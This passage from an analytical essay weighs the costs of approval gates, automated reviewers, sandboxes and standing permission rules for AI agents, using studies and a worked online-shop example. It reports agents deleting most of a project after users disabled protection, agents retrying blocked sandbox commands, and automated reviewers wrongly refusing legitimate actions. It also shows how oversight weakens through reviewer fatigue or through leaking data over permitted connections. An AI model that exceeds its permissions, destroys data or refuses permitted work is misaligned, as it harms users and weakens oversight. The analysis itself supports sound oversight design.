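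Yan's participants also refused some actions that the assistant needed to take. Those who had to review every action approved 94.1% of the required ones, so they refused about one in 17. A refusal delays the agent by a minute if it finds another way, but a customer who never gets a justified refund may not come back.

Automated reviewers make the same mistake, and companies don't always distinguish it from useful blocking. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of session records since mid-May 2026 contained at least one refusal by auto mode. Gusto takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. The figure doesn't show how many of the refusals were justified, though one engineer there told Vorwerck that those he had seen made sense.

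### Switching the gate off

Wang and colleagues note that a single request to restructure a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts. Many users avoid them. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and about 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for command-line instructions.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow anything written in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower, since a Python script can also delete a folder. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who have written a rule. If they cover only those with a rule, about 24% of users have a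 rule that allows practically anything.

Skipping prompts is reasonable in a throwaway copy of a project, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of these sessions ran in one. Elsewhere, skipping prompts weakens the gate, and tests of reviewers don't measure this effect. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, but a quarter of sessions have no gate and are as dangerous as the rest, the overall catch rate is 10.2%. Prompting half as often could therefore stop more harm, if people left the gate on.

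Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents damaging files and judged that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed too little for anyone to judge the command, and a few reports involved both problems. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Software could prevent some of these losses by turning the protection back on when the task ends.

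The reports can't show how well approval works when people use it, because people don't file complaints about deletions they refused. The collection therefore has no record of the harm that approval prompts prevented.

### Rules that users write in advance

A user could instead decide in advance what the agent may do, and answer requests only in the remaining cases. Yan's experiment also measured how much time this saves. Seven of the 18 actions in the experiment went beyond the task. One group set its own rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

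| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

Participants in every group let most of the required actions through. The share was 94.1% for those who had to decide on every action and 96.9% for those with model screening. Among participants Yan assigned at random, the group with its own rules completed 3.8 percentage points more than the group that decided on every action, but this difference could be due to chance.

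Writing the four rules removed seven approval requests per person but saved each person only about 13 seconds, and Yan can't rule out that it saved no time. The remaining requests took about nine seconds each, or 98 seconds per person, leaving roughly 31 seconds for writing the rules. On a second day the rules would already exist, so the saving could grow to about 45 seconds.

That saving came with weaker protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for most of their rules and then approved most of what they saw. Both actions that read private information were excessive, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked them without stopping anything useful, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. They couldn't know in advance which actions would come up, and "ask" probably looked like the careful choice.

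People also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, participants said which of several example actions an assistant should never take. They were later asked to approve 56 of the actions they had ruled out, because their rule for these was "ask", and they approved 24. Some may have had good reasons once they saw the details, but a "never" rule would have enforced their earlier decision.

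Model screening did better in this experiment, making eight fewer requests than full approval and blocking almost as much. Yan had the model judge each action once, before the study, and it happened to flag all seven excessive ones for approval. Screening would have looked worse if the model had let two of them through.

### A rule for a single gate

Whether one particular gate is worth having is a question of expected costs. The rule that follows is the author's own and not a published result. It uses these quantities:

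- p, the chance that the action is harmful;
- q, the reviewer's catch rate;
- L, the loss prevented by stopping it;
- c, the cost of asking;
- f, the chance that the reviewer wrongly refuses a harmless action;
- B, the benefit lost when that happens.

The gate prevents a loss only if the action is harmful and the reviewer stops it, so it saves p × q × L on average. Asking costs c whatever the answer. The action is harmless with probability 1 − p, and the reviewer then refuses it with probability f and loses B. The gate is therefore worthwhile when

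p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, each approval request costs $2, and the reviewer never refuses a harmless action. The table uses three catch rates from Anthropic's study: about 5% for testers who had seen 50 or more prompts, 13.6% for testers overall, and 89% for the classifier.

| Catch rate | Average saving if the loss is $20,000 | Average saving if the loss is $500,000 | Loss at which a $2 request pays for itself |
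|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.10 | $2.50 | $400,000 |
| 13.6% | $0.27 | $6.80 | about $147,000 |
| 89% | $1.78 | $44.50 | about $22,500 |

With $20,000 at stake, none of these reviewers is worth $2 a request, and even a perfect one would only break even. With $500,000 at stake, all three are worth it. But the tired reviewer would no longer be worth it if reviewers refused 6% of harmless actions, as Yan's participants did, and each refusal cost $20. The cost per request would then rise from $2 to $3.20, which is more than the $2.50 saved.

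If a classifier costs one cent a call rather than $2, wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, and wastes $1 with each wrong block, it pays for itself whenever the possible loss exceeds about $160. This is a good reason to let software check the thousands of routine calls that no person could sensibly review.

If a team already has a classifier, q for an added human reviewer includes only what the reviewer catches and the classifier misses. In Anthropic's study, this was six commands out of 1,053, or 0.57%. At that rate, a human check on every routine command would save 29 cents per request, even with $500,000 at stake. A reviewer who knows the project might catch many more of the commands the classifier misses than the testers did.

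The chance of harm, p, varies far more than the other quantities. It may be one in 10,000 for a routine command, but it is much higher for deleting the table of orders, which the shop's agent hardly ever has a good reason to do. If one such request in ten is a mistake and a tested backup limits the loss to $20,000, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes saves an average of $272 per request. A gate on that deletion is therefore worth having even with the backup, but a gate on every database command isn't.

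The rule uses averages, so it treats one loss of $500,000 as equal to 25 losses of $20,000. A small shop could survive the smaller losses one at a time but might close after the large one. Its owner can reasonably pay more for a gate that guards against the large loss than the gate saves on average, as people do when they buy insurance.

### When the reviewer gets tired

The rule above treats q as fixed, but each request may make the reviewer less attentive to the next. Turan models this with a reviewer whose reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

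r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer stops every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds C, the reviewer's capacity. The share stopped then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan combined this imaginary reviewer with a real language model that scored 125 agent actions for risk. Actions that scored below a chosen cut-off ran immediately, and the rest went to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because the model scored it too low or because the reviewer was tired. Turan tried different cut-offs to find the one that let the least danger through.

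| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best setting | Dangerous actions that got through at the best setting | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer received everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three capacities, sending every action to the reviewer was worse than sending about two-thirds. This result follows from the assumed reliability curve. If reliability stayed constant, the reviewer would stop the most danger by seeing every action. Turan says the curve's shape is an assumption that a study of human reviewers would have to test.

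Fatigue produces this result only if the model is also reasonably good at choosing which actions to skip. If it skipped actions at random, sending everything to the reviewer would still be best, because even the exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five, and no one reviews the skipped actions.

The 64% figure is not a good guide for real systems. Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, a far higher share than any ordinary agent produces. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers after a break, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. In a similar simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, each prompt made the next approval more likely, and the best approval policy depended on how strong they assumed this fatigue to be.

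*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful, but the code may also have improved, or they may have learned what to expect from it. The median reviewer did only 17 reviews, so the study doesn't show how approval rates would change for somebody who answers 60 prompts in an afternoon.

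If attention does fall, each routine request also weakens the reviews that follow, a cost that c leaves out. Suppose the shop has one important request a day, with a 1% chance of harm and $20,000 at stake. If the manager answers it first and catches 17% of bad requests, the review saves $34 on average. If 50 routine requests come first and the catch rate falls to 5%, it saves $10. That $24 loss adds 48 cents to the $2 the shop already pays for each routine request. This assumes that the prompts caused the drop among Anthropic's testers, which the study doesn't establish.

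### Sandboxes

An agent in a sandbox needs to ask for permission only when it has to go beyond the folders and network addresses it may use. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84% internally. Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, reports that agents in a sandbox stop 40% less often than agents without one. The companies counted different things in different products, so the figures don't show whose sandbox is better.

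A sandbox can block useful work. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox suited the task poorly, for example by blocking a program's tests. Repeated offers to run the failed command outside the sandbox then pushed people to disable it. Cursor's agents kept retrying blocked commands without asking for wider access until the developers changed the error message to show which restriction was responsible.

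A sandbox also doesn't prevent an agent from misusing the access it has. The agent can still damage any project file it may write to and, according to Anthropic's documentation, can use a permitted network connection to leak any data it can read. For the kitchen shop, a sandbox would suit work on the website's code, but it wouldn't help with refunds, because the agent has to connect to the payment company to issue them.

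Some companies now put an automated reviewer at the edge of the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement for OpenAI's Codex. Codex sessions with the reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it receives. Like the 97% approval rate among people, this rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions get through. Users also lose the chance to apply knowledge the reviewer lacks, such as which files belong to a colleague.

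Customers who like automated review still keep some approval gates. At Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto checks each call by hand when a session can change live infrastructure. Anthropic picked these customers for publicity, so their choices are weak evidence about users in general, but the gates they kept cover cases where p × L is likely to be high.

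### Plans and batches

One approval can cover many actions. If each approval costs $2 and the shop's manager approves 40 toaster refunds one at a time, the approvals cost $80. Checking all 40 in a single list takes five minutes, which costs about $5 at $60 an hour, plus the interruption. People may also review plans more carefully than individual requests, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often.

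Approving a list of actions with one click saves time, but the reviewer checks each action less closely. A tired manager can miss one wrong amount, so batch approval is safest when software can check every line against a simple rule, such as whether the amount matches the price paid.

A single review at the end of a task, as in YoloFS, causes even fewer interruptions, but it works only for changes the owner can still discard.

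### Narrow standing rules

The usual "always allow" button approves too many future requests. Someone who clicks it for one email with a brochure attached has also allowed every later email, whatever the recipient or attachment. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which offers narrower permissions, such as searching only one folder, and prompts the user again when a call goes beyond what they have allowed.

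Sixteen people tried both designs. They chose a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the ordinary button. ConLeash let 41.9% of the agent's calls through because an earlier permission covered them. Before the study, 13 participants said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, so a narrower button might help even people who don't read carefully.

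Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. By the team's definition, 291 of the 1,435 calls went beyond what the user had approved earlier. ConLeash flagged 278 of them, which shows that it can apply the team's definition fairly reliably, but not that all 278 calls were harmful or unwanted. Ordinary "always allow" permissions flagged none, which was certain in advance because they ignore the details of a call.

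Nobody looks at the calls that a standing rule covers. If the shop lets its agent reorder boxes without asking, the manager won't notice that the storeroom is already full. ConLeash also relies on a language model to describe each call before checking it against fixed rules. This takes 4.69 seconds per call without stored results, and a wrong description can lead to a missing or unnecessary prompt. The tested version couldn't express time limits such as "allow for today", which would be useful for a recall that lasts a week.

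Users need to choose such rules deliberately, because repeated approvals may only reflect habit or fatigue, as Salerno and colleagues warn. Yan suggests that the software propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient, and let the user confirm it.

### Other work while a request waits

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the agent continues with other tasks during a review and receives a notice when the reviewer decides. For the shop, this removes most of the wT term from the cost of asking, because only the customer with the $900 refund waits.

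Wang, Liu and Wang studied how to coordinate several agents that lack a piece of information, such as a delivery deadline, and can either look for it themselves or ask a person. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, since the person may answer before that work is finished. The best order for answering depends on all the questions waiting, so an agent can't determine its own place in the queue. In 864 artificial cases, a method that accounted for how tasks delay each other had total costs 18% to 31% lower on average than three common rules for when to ask.

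These results apply only partly to approvals. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that an agent can withdraw a question once it finds the answer itself, but an agent must never approve its own refund. The advice to ask early still applies. If the shop's agent knows at the start of a task that a refund will need approval, it should send the request before it drafts the email and updates the stock list.

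Continuing to work while a request is pending saves the agent's time but not the manager's. It can also waste work, such as when the agent writes an email promising a refund that the manager then refuses. The agent should therefore choose work that will be useful whether or not the manager approves. Several agents that never stop can also send one manager more requests than a single agent that waits, which brings back the manager's fatigue.

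### How many gates the shop needs

If irreversible actions are as common at the shop as Anthropic found among its customers, a gate on every one would send the manager about 80 requests a day, which would cost $160 at $2 each. Most would be ordinary emails to customers about their own orders, and the manager would have to pick out the few bad requests among them.

The rule for a single gate can also set the amount above which refunds need approval. Suppose one large refund in 100 is wrong, the manager catches half of the wrong ones, and wrong refusals cost nothing. Approval then pays for itself above $2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5), or $400, so the shop's limit of $500 is about right. If the manager catches only 13.6%, the break-even amount rises to about $1,470. Reviewing a $500 refund is worth the cost only if the manager catches at least 40% of wrong refunds, which the shop can test with the fake requests.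 If the manager catches fewer, the shop can raise the limit or show the manager better information, such as whether the refund is going to the card used for the order.
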